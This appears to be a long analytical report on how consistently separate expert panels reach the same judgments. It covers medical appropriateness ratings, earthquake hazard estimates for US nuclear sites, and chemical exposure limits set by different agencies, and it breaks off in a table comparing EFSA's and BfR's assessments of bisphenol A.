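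Pass marks set by different panels mostly differed little when one body chose the judges and laid down the procedure, although Malaysia and at least some of the exercises that Clauser and colleagues analysed were exceptions. The differences were often large when medical schools or states acted independently. This is the most consistent contrast, but institutions that work alone also choose their own methods, have their own students in mind and answer to their own policymakers, so it does not show which of these matters most. A single national panel would remove the visible disagreement between schools, because every school would use its mark. Any effect of the choice of panel would then apply equally to every candidate in the country, and comparing schools could no longer reveal it.

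## Medical and earthquake panels run in parallel

Medical schools or states that set different pass marks usually differ in their students and methods as well as their judges. Medical researchers have removed most of those other differences by drawing several panels at random from one list of experts and giving them identical cases. The panels agreed on most cases, but the number of real operations classified as inappropriate was about twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. In a less controlled comparison in the 1980s, two organisations separately questioned earthquake experts about the same American nuclear sites, and the two organisations' average hazard estimates differed by orders of magnitude.

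### Rating a procedure from 1 to 9

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed the appropriateness method in the mid-1980s. They wanted to know how many patients were having procedures they did not need and how many were missing procedures they did. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) explain in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* that clinical trials often cannot settle this because they do not cover the wide range of patients doctors see every day.

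The organisers first review the research and write a list of clinical scenarios. One scenario in the manual describes a patient with severe angina despite the best drug treatment, disease in two coronary arteries, a weakened heart and a low to moderate surgical risk. Lists have run from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery. Each panel member ignores cost and rates the procedure in every scenario from 1 (expected harms greatly outweigh expected benefits) to 9 (expected benefits greatly outweigh expected harms).

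The panel members first rate the scenarios at home. Then they meet for a day or two, compare their ratings with the rest of the panel's, discuss the differences and rate again. The moderator does not press them to agree. A procedure is inappropriate for a scenario if its median rating is 1 to 3, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and appropriate if it is 7 to 9. A scenario on which the members are badly split counts as uncertain whatever its median. To measure underuse, the panel also rates the appropriate procedures for necessity, again from 1 to 9. A procedure is necessary if the median is at least 7 and the panel is not split. A doctor who failed to offer a necessary procedure would be giving improper care.

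These rules fix the dividing lines in advance, so a panel decides only where each scenario falls. But a panel that is more sceptical of surgery will give lower ratings throughout, which has the same effect as moving the lines. Because the median on a nine-member panel is the fifth-highest rating, one member who changes a 4 to a 3 can also turn an uncertain scenario into an inappropriate one.

### Three panels for each of two operations

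Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, ran three nine-member panels in parallel for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three for hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. Specialty societies nominated the experts, and the researchers chose among them by stratified random sampling so that each panel mixed several disciplines. The three panels for each procedure rated the same scenarios independently.

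| Judgment | Agreement between pairs of panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary revascularisation: inappropriate or not | 95, 94 and 96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary revascularisation: necessary or not | 93, 92 and 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy: inappropriate or not | 88, 70 and 74% | 0.51 |

The coronary panels' percentage agreement was slightly lower for necessity than for inappropriateness, but their kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was far higher for necessity. The two measures differ because the panels rated few scenarios inappropriate, which makes chance agreement high. If the three-way kappa is based on the average agreement between pairs, as it usually is, the published figures imply that the panels rated only about 5 per cent of scenarios inappropriate and would have agreed on about 90 per cent by chance. For necessity, chance agreement works out at about 55 per cent.

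Fitch and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that panels agree less when the research is weaker, since trials had produced much better evidence on coronary procedures than on hysterectomy. The percentages support this, but the two kappas for overuse are almost identical. The percentages are probably more relevant to a woman considering a hysterectomy. Two of the three pairs of panels disagreed on 26 and 30 per cent of the scenarios, so there was a substantial chance that another panel would have classified her case differently.

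### How a few disputed cases can double a rate

Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients who had undergone the two operations. The proportion of cases classified as inappropriate varied by 100 per cent between panels, so the highest was about twice the lowest. The proportion classified as necessary varied by only 20 per cent.

If a category is rare, two panels can agree closely on individual cases even when one includes twice as many as the other. In the invented example below, panel B includes every patient that panel A includes, plus a few more.

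| Invented verdicts on 100 patients | Panel A: yes | Panel B: yes | Patients they agree on | Kappa | Variation in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 5 | 10 | 95 | 0.64 | 100% |
| Necessary | 50 | 60 | 90 | 0.80 | 20% |

The panels disagree on twice as many patients in the second row, but the rate varies much less because it starts from 50 instead of 5. The contrast between 100 and 20 per cent in the real study therefore does not show that the panels found inappropriate care harder to recognise than necessary care.

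Agreement on scenarios also differs from agreement on patients because each scenario counts once, however many patients fit it. Fitch and colleagues note that the lists include combinations of symptoms and test results that rarely or never occur in practice. Panels can agree on hundreds of these without affecting a hospital's figures, while a dispute over one common scenario may reclassify a large group of patients. Disputes may cancel out in the overall rate if each panel is stricter on some scenarios, but they add up if one panel is stricter on nearly all of them.

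Three panels that rated 2,894 scenarios for cataract surgery show how far the two measures can diverge. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) reports that 1,020 actual operations fell into only 259 of the scenarios, 9 per cent of the list. One panel consisted entirely of ophthalmologists. The other two drew on several specialties; one met and the other worked by mail.

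| Verdict | Ophthalmologists | Multispecialty, met | Multispecialty, by mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios rated inappropriate | 0.4% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Actual operations rated inappropriate | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Actual operations rated uncertain | 8% | 7% | 26% |
| Actual operations rated appropriate | 92% | 92% | 70% |

The panel of ophthalmologists rated 92 per cent of the operations appropriate, as did the multispecialty panel that met. But the multispecialty panel rated about sixteen times as many scenarios inappropriate as the ophthalmologists did. Most of the scenarios they disputed evidently described few of these patients. The two multispecialty panels, by contrast, rated similar shares of the scenarios inappropriate but differed by 22 percentage points on how many operations were appropriate. The weighted kappa for all three panels was 0.53, which does not reveal either pattern.

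Unlike the exam studies, this one also compared panels from different professions. The ophthalmologists judged about 1 of 1,020 operations inappropriate, while the other panels judged roughly 19 and 36 inappropriate. The ophthalmologists may know better when cataract surgery helps, or they may be more favourable to a procedure their own specialty performs. The ratings are consistent with either explanation.

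Shekelle and colleagues concluded that appropriateness criteria may be useful for comparing populations but should not, by themselves, direct the care of individual patients. Two panels can disagree about how much overuse there is and still agree on how hospitals compare. For example, a lenient panel's criteria might classify 5 per cent of operations at one hospital and 10 per cent at another as inappropriate, while a strict panel's criteria classify 10 and 20 per cent. Both show twice as much overuse at the second hospital. This works only if the disputed scenarios are about equally common at both hospitals, and it does not help a patient whose own case is in dispute.

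### Panels that worked by mail or online

Meeting in person might itself lead panels to different conclusions, as may have happened with the Malaysian dentists. For both coronary revascularisation and hysterectomy, Washington and colleagues compared three in-person panels with one that worked entirely by mail, a cheaper method. Agreement between the two methods on overuse had a kappa of 0.57 for coronary revascularisation and 0.70 for hysterectomy, and the kappa for coronary underuse was 0.76. The researchers judged this similar to the reproducibility of the in-person process. With only one mail panel per procedure, the result is weak evidence about meetings in general, but it suggests that removing the meeting made little difference.

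No coronary scenario was rated inappropriate by one method and appropriate or necessary by the other, and only 3 of 636 hysterectomy cases received opposite verdicts, so nearly all the disagreements must have involved the uncertain category. If the same was true of the three panels in the 1998 study, the doubled rate mostly reflects operations that one panel thought harmful on balance and another thought doubtful, rather than operations that another panel would have recommended.

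Khodyakov, Hempel and colleagues (2011), in *Conducting Online Expert panels*, put a more open-ended question to four panels on RAND's ExpertLens system. They randomly assigned 119 specialists in healthcare quality to two panels of about 20 people and two of about 40. Each panel decided which of 11 features define "continuous quality improvement", a term that researchers and hospitals were using inconsistently. Members rated the features, debated them on anonymous message boards and rated them again. A feature counted as important if at least two-thirds of the panel rated it above 3 on a five-point scale. Seventy-nine people completed the final ratings.

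After the discussion, members of the same panel were closer together on 36 of 43 judgments, but the panels were not closer to each other. All four had reached the same verdict on seven of the 11 features before the discussion, and on only five afterwards. The final four-way kappa was 0.36. Two panels agreed on every feature, so anyone who had run only those two would have thought the process perfectly reproducible. Some disagreements were very narrow. One feature had the support of 66.7 per cent of one panel and 63.6 per cent of another, which put them on opposite sides of the two-thirds rule. Khodyakov and colleagues treated any kappa of 0.2 or more as acceptable, which is a lenient standard for a method meant to settle a definition.

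Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) gave the most favourable overall verdict, in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse*. They reviewed 37 methodological studies and found kappas between panels of 0.52 to 0.83. Those figures cover only coronary bypass surgery and hysterectomy. Both ends of the range match the coronary results from 1998, so the review appears to rely heavily on that one experiment. Shekelle was an author of both papers. Repeating the same ratings to test their stability gave kappas of 0.64 to 0.81, though for a partly different set of operations. Lawson and colleagues endorsed the method for studying variation in rates, which is close to the use allowed in the 1998 paper.

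### Two hazard estimates for the same nuclear sites

Earthquake panels estimate a quantity rather than sort cases. They mainly produce a hazard curve, which gives the annual probability that shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength. To draw one, analysts combine judgments about where earthquakes start, how large and frequent they are, and how shaking weakens with distance. If a regulator sets the annual probability for the shaking a plant must withstand, engineers read the level of shaking off the curve, so a higher curve from the panel means the plant must withstand stronger shaking.

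Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so estimates of the hazard there rely heavily on expert judgment. In the 1980s the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, to reconsider the likelihood that an earthquake like the one in Charleston in 1886 would strike there again or elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. Two large studies followed. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 reactor sites for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which is funded by the power industry, covered most of the same sites.

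*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes how the two groups used their experts differently. Livermore questioned experts individually and combined their answers. One panel assessed the sources of earthquakes and another assessed the shaking, and each member of the second panel weighted a set of ground-motion models. EPRI organised its experts on earthquake sources into teams and questioned each team. For the shaking, a few analysts at one consulting company held workshops, chose three models and assigned the weights themselves.

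The National Research Council, in its review of the work by Budnitz and colleagues, explains that the Livermore and EPRI studies ranked the sites by hazard in roughly the same order. But Livermore's mean estimates of the annual probability of strong shaking were consistently higher, often by orders of magnitude. Examiners can also rank questions alike and still set different pass marks, though their differences are much smaller. The medians were closer, but Livermore's was still well above EPRI's at two of the Council's three example sites. Livermore also reported much wider uncertainty.

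The means differed more than the medians because a few very high estimates can dominate an average. Suppose five experts put the annual probability of damaging shaking at 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 in a million. The median is 10 and the mean is about 29. If the last expert says 1,000 instead of 100, the median is still 10 but the mean rises to about 209. One expert can thus raise the official hazard about sevenfold. The US Department of Energy (DOE, 1992) reported that median estimates appeared stable, and that Livermore had used more ground-motion models than EPRI, covering a large range of opinion. EPRI's narrower range may therefore reflect how few people chose its models more than how well anyone understood the shaking.

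### Why the earthquake studies differed

In its first investigation, in 1987, Livermore found three differences in the inputs. The groups had used different minimum earthquake sizes and different models of ground motion, and only Livermore had corrected for ground conditions at each site. The National Research Council pointed out that these differences explained why the answers differed, but not why competent scientists with much the same knowledge had chosen such different inputs.

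Later work at Livermore traced the gap to how each study had questioned its experts. According to the Council, once researchers accounted for this, the difference in the means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors. The Council considered the remaining difference satisfactory given the uncertainties. Livermore questioned experts on ground motion again in the early 1990s, this time asking them to estimate the shaking directly for particular earthquake sizes and distances instead of weighting existing models.

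Budnitz and colleagues were more cautious about the cause, writing that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged. They agreed, though, that procedure was an important factor, and that it was more often to blame than geology when hazard studies disagree. In earlier studies, they wrote, experts had too little time to challenge each other face to face, and some never saw what their answers implied for the final hazard. They also found that analysts often decided in advance to weight everyone equally, so an outlier with little supporting evidence could drive the result. These causes are plausible, but each organisation used its own experts and its own procedure, so comparing their studies cannot show how far apart two panels would have been under identical rules, and the medical experiments are better evidence on that question.

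### Estimating the range of expert views

Budnitz and his six colleagues made up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up in 1993. Some sponsors and participants at first wanted it to resolve the differences between the two studies, but the committee chose to write guidance for future studies, and it changed what a panel was supposed to produce. A study should represent "the center, the body, and the range" of interpretations that the wider community of informed experts would reach if it did the work itself. The committee did not expect experts to agree on one correct interpretation of such limited data.

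On this view, a panel is a sample of that community. Its members first evaluate the competing models and give their own estimates and uncertainties. They then estimate how views would be distributed across the whole community if everyone had seen the same data and heard the same arguments. A facilitator runs the debates, combines the results and takes responsibility for them. The committee reserved this full procedure for the most contentious questions. For simpler ones, a single analyst or team could survey the literature and consult experts.

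The new goal should make separate panels easier to reconcile. Two panels might favour different models yet agree on which models are credible and roughly how much support each deserves. In the committee's own trial workshops, experts disagreed, even after thorough discussion, about which ground-motion model they would use if they could have only one. Yet they gave very similar weights when asked to weight the whole set of models. These experts had debated with each other, though, so a separate group might have settled on different weights.

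The committee expected equal weights to suit most cases, but it allowed the facilitator to give less weight to an expert whose opinion did not represent the community. This limits jumps in the mean like the one in the five-expert example, and it would probably bring different panels' results closer together. But a minority view that later proves correct might then barely affect the hazard estimate.

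The NRC later reworded the goal in its 2012 guidance to refer to the range of "technically defensible interpretations", and it kept that phrase in its *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018). Under the 2018 guidelines, a study team collects the data and models that the community has proposed, then decides which are defensible and how much weight each deserves. It must discard any interpretation it does not find credible, instead of giving it a token weight. The team therefore judges the community's views as well as describing them, and two teams could disagree about which views are credible.

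The NRC also encouraged nuclear operators to pool resources and develop shared regional models, which they could adapt to each site. It expected this to save time and make results more consistent across sites. But the results would be consistent largely because they used the same inputs, so their agreement would provide little evidence of what an independent team would have found.

According to the 2018 guidelines, no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the right range, and if one existed, nobody would need the study. Confidence has to come from the process and from a panel of reviewers who follow the work throughout and confirm in writing that the team considered the evidence fairly. Even without a known answer to compare the range with, the NRC could find out whether it is reproducible by giving the same data to a second team. The NRC does not include such a repeat among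 the five features it requires of every study.

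## Surveys of the limits agencies set for the same chemicals

Only two organisations made the large estimates of earthquake hazard at American reactors, but more than a dozen may set a limit for the same chemical, so researchers can compare published lists across hundreds of substances. Limits on the most lenient list in the largest survey are on average less than three times as high as those on the strictest, but limits for individual chemicals sometimes differ more than a hundredfold. Many bodies copied limits from each other and others set them for different purposes, so neither figure directly shows what a second panel would have decided.

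### From an animal study to a limit

A panel first gathers the studies of a substance and decides which are reliable and relevant. It then picks the critical effect, usually the harm that appears at the lowest dose, and the study that measured it best. The panel takes the point of departure from that study. This is often the highest dose that did no harm, or the lowest dose tested if even that did harm. It may also be a benchmark dose, which analysts find by fitting a curve to the results to estimate the dose that causes a chosen amount of harm, such as an effect in 10 per cent of animals. The panel may adjust the dose if, for example, resting rats breathed the substance for six hours a day and active workers will breathe it for eight.

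Next, the panel divides by uncertainty factors, often including one for a study that lasted weeks instead of a working lifetime. For substances that cause cancer by damaging DNA, panels often assume no dose is entirely safe, so they choose an acceptable risk and calculate the matching exposure. Regulators have tended to accept a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 for workers, according to Deveau, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *The Global Landscape of Occupational Exposure Limits*. Some bodies publish a limit based on health alone, while others raise it if employers could not afford to meet it or instruments could not measure so little.

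In an invented example, two panels rely on the same four-week study of rats breathing a solvent. The rats were unaffected at 30 mg/m³, but their livers were slightly enlarged at 90 and damaged at 270. The first panel considers the slight enlargement a harmless adaptation, and the second considers it harmful.

| Step (invented figures) | First panel | Second panel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of departure | 90 mg/m³ | 30 mg/m³ | 3 |
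| Factor for the short study | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Factor for differences between species and people | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Limit | 15 mg/m³ | 0.5 mg/m³ | 30 |

A toxicologist could defend either choice at every step, yet the limits differ thirtyfold. If each panel chose by coin toss at each step, a gap that wide would occur one time in 32. The panels would set identical limits 3 times in 16, and in a third of those cases two disagreements would have cancelled out. But a panel that is cautious at one step is probably more likely to be cautious at the next, so wide gaps should be more common than coin tosses would produce.

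Adjusting for feasibility can hide a disagreement as well as create one. If the second panel's government decides that factories cannot get below 5 mg/m³, it will publish that as its limit. The published limits will be only threefold apart, although the toxicologists disagree as much as before.

### Comparing whole lists

Schenk, Hansson and colleagues (2008), in *Occupational exposure limits*, compared the workplace limits of 18 bodies, including 15 national or regional regulators. The lists covered 1,341 substances, but only 25 appeared on all of them. Another 460 appeared on just one list, so about a third of the substances had no second limit to compare.

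To measure how strict each list was overall, they divided its limits by a fixed benchmark and took the geometric mean of the ratios. In this kind of average, a limit twice as high as the benchmark and one half as high cancel out. The benchmark contained 191 limits, mostly from a 1946 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private scientific association. Most lists averaged between 0.28 and 0.41 of the benchmark. Poland's list was the strictest, at 0.23. The most lenient, at 0.61, came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets legal limits for American workplaces. On average, OSHA's limits were about 2.7 times as high as Poland's. The paper's abstract gives the difference as nearly 40 per cent, which seems to come from subtracting the averages instead of dividing them.

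Two lists can have similar average limits but disagree on particular chemicals. In an invented example from Schenk and colleagues, one list has limits of 20, 15 and 10 parts per million (ppm), and the other has 200, 15 and 1. By their measure the lists are equally strict, although two of the three limits differ tenfold.

Deveau and colleagues cite a comparison of limits from eight bodies, which differed at least 100-fold for 14 substances. The widest gaps were about 200-fold, for ethylene dibromide and tetranitromethane. Newer limits can differ as widely. For diacetyl, a butter flavouring that can damage the lungs, *Impacts of risk assessment data, assumptions, and methods* reports recommended limits from 1 to 200 parts per billion and describes a range that wide as "not atypical". Schenk, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Occupational exposure limits for reproductive toxicants*, examined 14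 sources of limits for substances known to harm fertility or unborn children. They found that limits for the same substance could vary greatly and that 47 per cent of the substances had no limit from any source.

Neither the 2008 survey nor Deveau and colleagues give the share of limits that are identical, but there are figures for single substances, such as crystalline silica, a dust that causes lung disease. *Occupational exposure to respirable crystalline silica and lung cancer* found limits in 11 countries, five of which used 0.05 mg/m³. Agreement can be low even on a yes-or-no question. Deveau and colleagues describe a comparison of seven bodies that label chemicals as hazardous through the skin. Of the 480 chemicals labelled by at least one body, about 3 per cent were labelled by all seven and 47 per cent by only one. A missing label does not always indicate disagreement, because some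 bodies may never have assessed the chemical.

### American limits side by side

The United States has several sets of exposure limits for the same workplaces. OSHA's limits are law, and California enforces its own. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, recommends limits to OSHA but cannot enforce them. OSHA's *Permissible Exposure Limits* lists all three sets together, with the California and NIOSH figures as of November 2021.

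| Average over the working day (ppm) | OSHA | California | NIOSH | OSHA ÷ NIOSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |
| Toluene | 200 | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| Styrene | 100 | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| Carbon disulfide | 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Ethylene dichloride | 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Ethylene dibromide | 20 | peak limit only | 0.045 | 444 |

OSHA and NIOSH both set a daily average limit for eight of the substances in the full table, and they set the same limit for three of them. The gap between their limits for ethylene dibromide is more than twice the maximum gap that Deveau and colleagues cite for the same chemical, so the extremes in a survey evidently depend on which lists it includes.

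ACGIH is usually stricter than OSHA too. For n-hexane, a solvent that damages nerves, Deveau and colleagues list 500 ppm for OSHA, 50 for both NIOSH and ACGIH, and 20 for the European Union's scientific committee. ACGIH's limit for silica is 0.025 mg/m³, half of OSHA's. For vanadium pentoxide fume, *Vanadium’s journey from essential trace metal to emerging environmental pollutant* gives 0.1 mg/m³ for OSHA and 0.05 for both NIOSH and ACGIH.

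The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has begun setting its own workplace limits under a different law, and these are lower still. Maier (2024) compared them with other bodies' limits in a presentation. For the degreasing solvent trichloroethylene, EPA's limit was 0.0011 ppm and ACGIH's was 10 ppm, about nine thousand times higher. OSHA's legal limit is 100 ppm.

### Limits for emergencies and for the public

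Two American programmes publish limits for people caught in a chemical release, each covering three degrees of harm. EPA's Acute Exposure Guideline Levels (AEGLs) apply to exposures from 10 minutes to 8 hours, and the American Industrial Hygiene Association's Emergency Response Planning Guidelines (ERPGs) apply only to exposures of up to an hour. EPA's *Acute Dose-Response Values for Screening Risk Assessments* (2014) lists both. For an hour's exposure to 1,3-butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, the AEGL for mild effects was 1,500 mg/m³ and the ERPG was 22 mg/m³, a 68-fold difference. At the next level of harm the difference was 27-fold. For bis(chloromethyl) ether, a carcinogen, the AEGL at that same level was stricter, at 0.21 mg/m³ compared with 0.47 mg/m³ for the ERPG. The AEGLs for both chemicals were still interim values.

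Fewer such comparisons will be possible for newer limits. *AEGL*, a guide from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), explains that the two programmes divide the work, so newer ERPGs cover only chemicals for which no AEGL is planned.

*Measurements of Hazardous Air Pollutants in Communities Necessitate Review of Air Quality* (Barsanti and Isaacman-VanWertz, 2026) used EPA's limits for 92 chemicals as a reference and compared them with limits from the federal Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry and California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment. This comparison comes closest to asking several bodies the same question, because all three consider the public's long-term exposure and harms other than cancer, and all aim to protect sensitive people.

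The agencies are about equally cautious overall, but their limits for a particular chemical can easily differ by a factor of ten. At the median, the federal health agency's limits match EPA's, and California's are 0.6 times as high as EPA's. A tenth of the federal health agency's limits are at least ten times stricter than EPA's, and another tenth are more than five times as lenient. A tenth of California's limits are at least fifty times stricter than EPA's, and another tenth are more than ten times as lenient.

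### How much each cause explains

OSHA's limits are the clearest example of how limits differ because of their age. After a new safety law passed in 1970, OSHA adopted most of its limits from standards that had come from ACGIH's 1968 list. It has since issued full new standards with limits for only 16 substances. OSHA describes many of its limits as outdated and advises employers to consider the alternatives from California, NIOSH and ACGIH. An exhibit that OSHA (2019) published attributes the slow pace to the formal rulemaking that every change has required since 1972. A federal court also struck down the large update that OSHA issued in 1989.

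In the 2008 survey, OSHA's limits averaged 1.75 times ACGIH's. Since most of OSHA's limits were ACGIH's own 1968 figures, much of that gap reflects differences between ACGIH's earlier and later panels. ACGIH lowered its existing limits by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1995 and 2005. At that rate, they would have fallen by a factor of 1.75 between 1968 and 2005. The match is partly luck, because ACGIH does not revise its limits at a steady pace, but the age of OSHA's limits alone could account for the average gap between these two lists. The effect of age may itself have more than one cause, because ACGIH's later panels had newer studies and may also have been less willing to accept risk.

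Panels also use different evidence. *Does industry take the susceptible subpopulation of asthmatic individuals into consideration* examines the use of experiments on people with asthma in ten sets of short-term limits. For formaldehyde, the documents behind nine sets cited such experiments, but only the AEGL panel used any as key studies. For chlorine there was only one such experiment, and all five bodies that cited it relied on it. Deveau and colleagues write that some bodies accept unpublished industry studies while others use only published research, and that some prefer human data to better-controlled animal experiments.

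The effect of judgment is easier to measure, because researchers can hold the evidence fixed. In *Derivation of occupational exposure limits*, Schneider, Dilger and colleagues applied the default uncertainty factors from five European and German rulebooks to two hypothetical rat studies. They also used data on how chemicals' effects differ between species and between people to estimate the chance that each total factor would protect 99 per cent of workers.

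| Rulebook | Total factor, four-week feeding study | Total factor, three-month inhalation study | Chance of protecting 99% of workers, inhalation study |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for biocides | 600 | 50 | 71% |
| EU rules for chemicals in general | 300 | 25 | 53% |
| German Committee on Hazardous Substances | 120 | 10 | 30% |
| German MAK Commission | 48 | 4 | 12% |
| ECETOC (industry-funded centre) | 72 | 3 | 9% |

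The default factors alone would make the limits differ 12.5-fold for the feeding study and 17-fold for the inhalation study. For benzoic acid, a preservative, Schneider and colleagues applied the rules to a real no-effect level and got limits from 0.08 to 4.2 mg/m³, a fiftyfold range. The largest part of that range comes from a factor of 6 for longer exposure, which ECETOC's rules omit because they assume that lung irritation does not worsen with time. Uncertainty factors also explain most of a disagreement between three expert groups over hydrogen sulphide, according to *The Scientific Basis for Occupational Exposure Limits for Hydrogen Sulphide*.

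Maier gave rough estimates of how much different judgments lower EPA's new workplace limits. Larger uncertainty factors typically lower a limit 3- to 10-fold, and assuming that a carcinogen has no safe dose lowers it 30- to 100-fold. Choosing an unusual critical effect can lower it more than 100-fold. These are rules of thumb for one agency, but they suggest that the choice of critical effect or cancer model can matter more than the uncertainty factors that Schneider and colleagues varied.

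An agency's legal mandate is not a reliable guide to how strict its limits are. American law requires OSHA to ensure, as far as practicable, that no employee's health suffers, while ACGIH aims only to protect "nearly all workers". Yet OSHA's limits are usually higher, partly because it must consider feasibility and ACGIH does not. In 2008, Schenk and colleagues found no evidence that the legal status or stated aims of a list of limits explained how strict it was. Finland said that its list contained concentrations known to be hazardous, but its limits were among the lower ones. The EU said that nearly all its limits were based on health alone, but its list appeared to be the second most lenient.

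The choice of benchmark helps explain the EU result. For substances missing from ACGIH's 1946 list, Schenk and colleagues used the EU's own limits as the benchmark, so about 70 of the EU's 102 ratios compare a limit with itself and equal 1. The EU's average on the other 32 is about 0.18, which does not look lenient. The comparison between OSHA and Poland is sounder, because each covers at least 162 of the 191 benchmark substances.

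Neither the 2008 survey nor Deveau and colleagues estimated how much of the total spread any cause explained. Researchers would need to know the reasoning behind each limit as well as its value, and Schenk and colleagues found that only the Swedish, Japanese and EU lists even showed when each limit had last changed.

### Agreement that comes from copying

Identical limits are good evidence that different panels would reach the same result only if separate panels derived them. If ten governments adopt an ACGIH limit without reviewing it, eleven lists will have the same limit based on one panel's judgment. All the countries in the 2008 survey except Estonia and Poland started with ACGIH's values, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. Deveau and colleagues note that many Canadian provinces still turn those values into law. The 25 substances on all 18 lists had all been on ACGIH's list in 1946.

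Other bodies have also copied limits. According to CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, NIOSH took several of its limits for carcinogens from OSHA's 1989 update. In Germany, the MAK Commission proposed 0.5 mg/m³ for benzoic acid, and the Committee on Hazardous Substances adopted it as the legal limit. The committee's default factor for differences between species and between people is 5, but the commission used 2, so the committee would probably have set a limit of about 0.2 mg/m³ if it had derived one itself.

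*Occupational exposure limits and REACH requirements in workplace risk management* explains that EU countries must set their national limits at or below the EU's, which forces some convergence. But RIVM (2022), the Dutch public health institute, counted about 1,400 substances that had a limit in at least one member state but none at EU level, so the rule did not affect them.

Copying also spreads any errors in the original. Schenk and colleagues cite an analysis that found more than a sixth of the limits on ACGIH's 1986 list relied heavily or entirely on unpublished communications from companies. Another analysis found that the 1976 limits matched exposures already common in industry better than they matched the levels that caused harm.

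Limits with the same number can still differ. OSHA and NIOSH both allow an average of 3 ppm of hydrogen fluoride, but OSHA's average applies to eight hours and NIOSH's to shifts of up to ten hours. NIOSH also sets a 15-minute ceiling of 6 ppm, which OSHA does not.

### Gaps between answers to different questions

Differing limits can make panels look less consistent than they are. For n-hexane, EPA publishes a figure of 0.2 ppm for people who breathe the solvent throughout their lives and another of 3,300 ppm for up to eight hours in an emergency. The second figure is 16,500 times the first, but they do not contradict each other because they cover different exposures.

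Comparisons of limits for workers and the public have a similar problem. A worker is exposed for about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a workplace limit could be 4.2 times as high as one for continuous exposure and still give the same weekly average. Barsanti and Isaacman-VanWertz estimate that uncertainty factors could reasonably be 10 to 100 times smaller for healthy workers than for the public. Together, these adjustments would make workplace limits 42 to 420 times as high. At the median, NIOSH's limits are about 300 times as high as EPA's limits for the public, so the typical gap need not reflect any disagreement about the toxicology. For the most toxic chemicals, the gap is 1,000 to 10,000-fold, more than these adjustments can explain. Barsanti and Isaacman-VanWertz suggest that old measuring instruments, pressure from other interests or different toxicity data may be responsible,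 but they cannot tell which from their data.

Expert bodies can also protect the same workers against different harms. Schneider and colleagues describe limits for diisocyanates, chemicals used in polyurethane that can cause asthma. Germany's MAK Commission proposed a limit for toluene diisocyanates equivalent to 3.4 µg/m³ of their reactive groups. It based this limit on irritation and warned about allergic sensitisation in a separate label. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 0.1 µg/m³ for diisocyanates and related compounds, a level at which it expected an extra asthma risk of 1 per cent. The German limit is 34 times the Dutch one, but another German panel following the same rules would also have left sensitisation to the label and might have chosen a similar limit.

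## Separate expert groups judging the same chemical evidence

Surveys of published limits mix old limits with new ones and copied limits with original ones. Bisphenol A and two fluorinated chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, allow a closer comparison because several groups assessed each within a few years, with largely the same studies available. For bisphenol A, two public bodies set safe daily intakes from food that differed a thousandfold. For PFOA, three teams of volunteers conferred during their work and agreed on a range whose top is only seven times its bottom. Their separate estimates had been much further apart.

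### Two safe intakes for bisphenol A

Bisphenol A is a starting material for polycarbonate plastic, and traces of it pass from containers into food and medicines. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut its tolerable daily intake for the chemical from 4,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2. BfR, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, rejected that figure and published its own the same year, 200 nanograms per kilogram.

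EFSA's panel started from a 2016 experiment in which pregnant and nursing mice received bisphenol A. Their offspring had a higher percentage of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, in the spleen. The panel converted the dose linked to that increase into an equivalent human dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram a day and divided it by 50. EMA (2023), the European Medicines Agency, describes the parts of that factor in a report it wrote jointly with EFSA. Two parts were standard defaults, one for remaining differences in sensitivity between animals and people and one for differences among people. The panel added a third for uncertainties in the bisphenol A assessment. The usual defaults are 2.5 and 10, so the third must have been 2:

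8.2 ÷ (2.5 × 10 × 2) = 8.2 ÷ 50 = 0.164, rounded to 0.2.

COT's *Evaluations by Regulatory bodies since the EFSA 2023 Opinion* (2025), an unfinalised discussion paper for Britain's Committee on Toxicity, describes how Germany's BfR derived its threshold. BfR started from lower sperm counts in rats. It calculated a benchmark dose of 26,000 nanograms per kilogram a day from one study, and in another the rats were unaffected at 50,000. It then gave each source of uncertainty a probability distribution and combined these, rather than multiplying fixed factors together, to find a dose that would protect 99 per cent of people with 95 per cent confidence. The result was 200 nanograms, 130 times lower than the benchmark dose in rats.

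| Choice | EFSA | BfR |
|---|---|---|
| Critical effect | More Th17 cells in young mice | Lower sperm count in rats |
| Studies considered | Mostly from 2013 to 2018 | Earlier and later ones too, but only on effects EFSA had found critical |
| Conversion to a human dose | A single factor | A range of factors |
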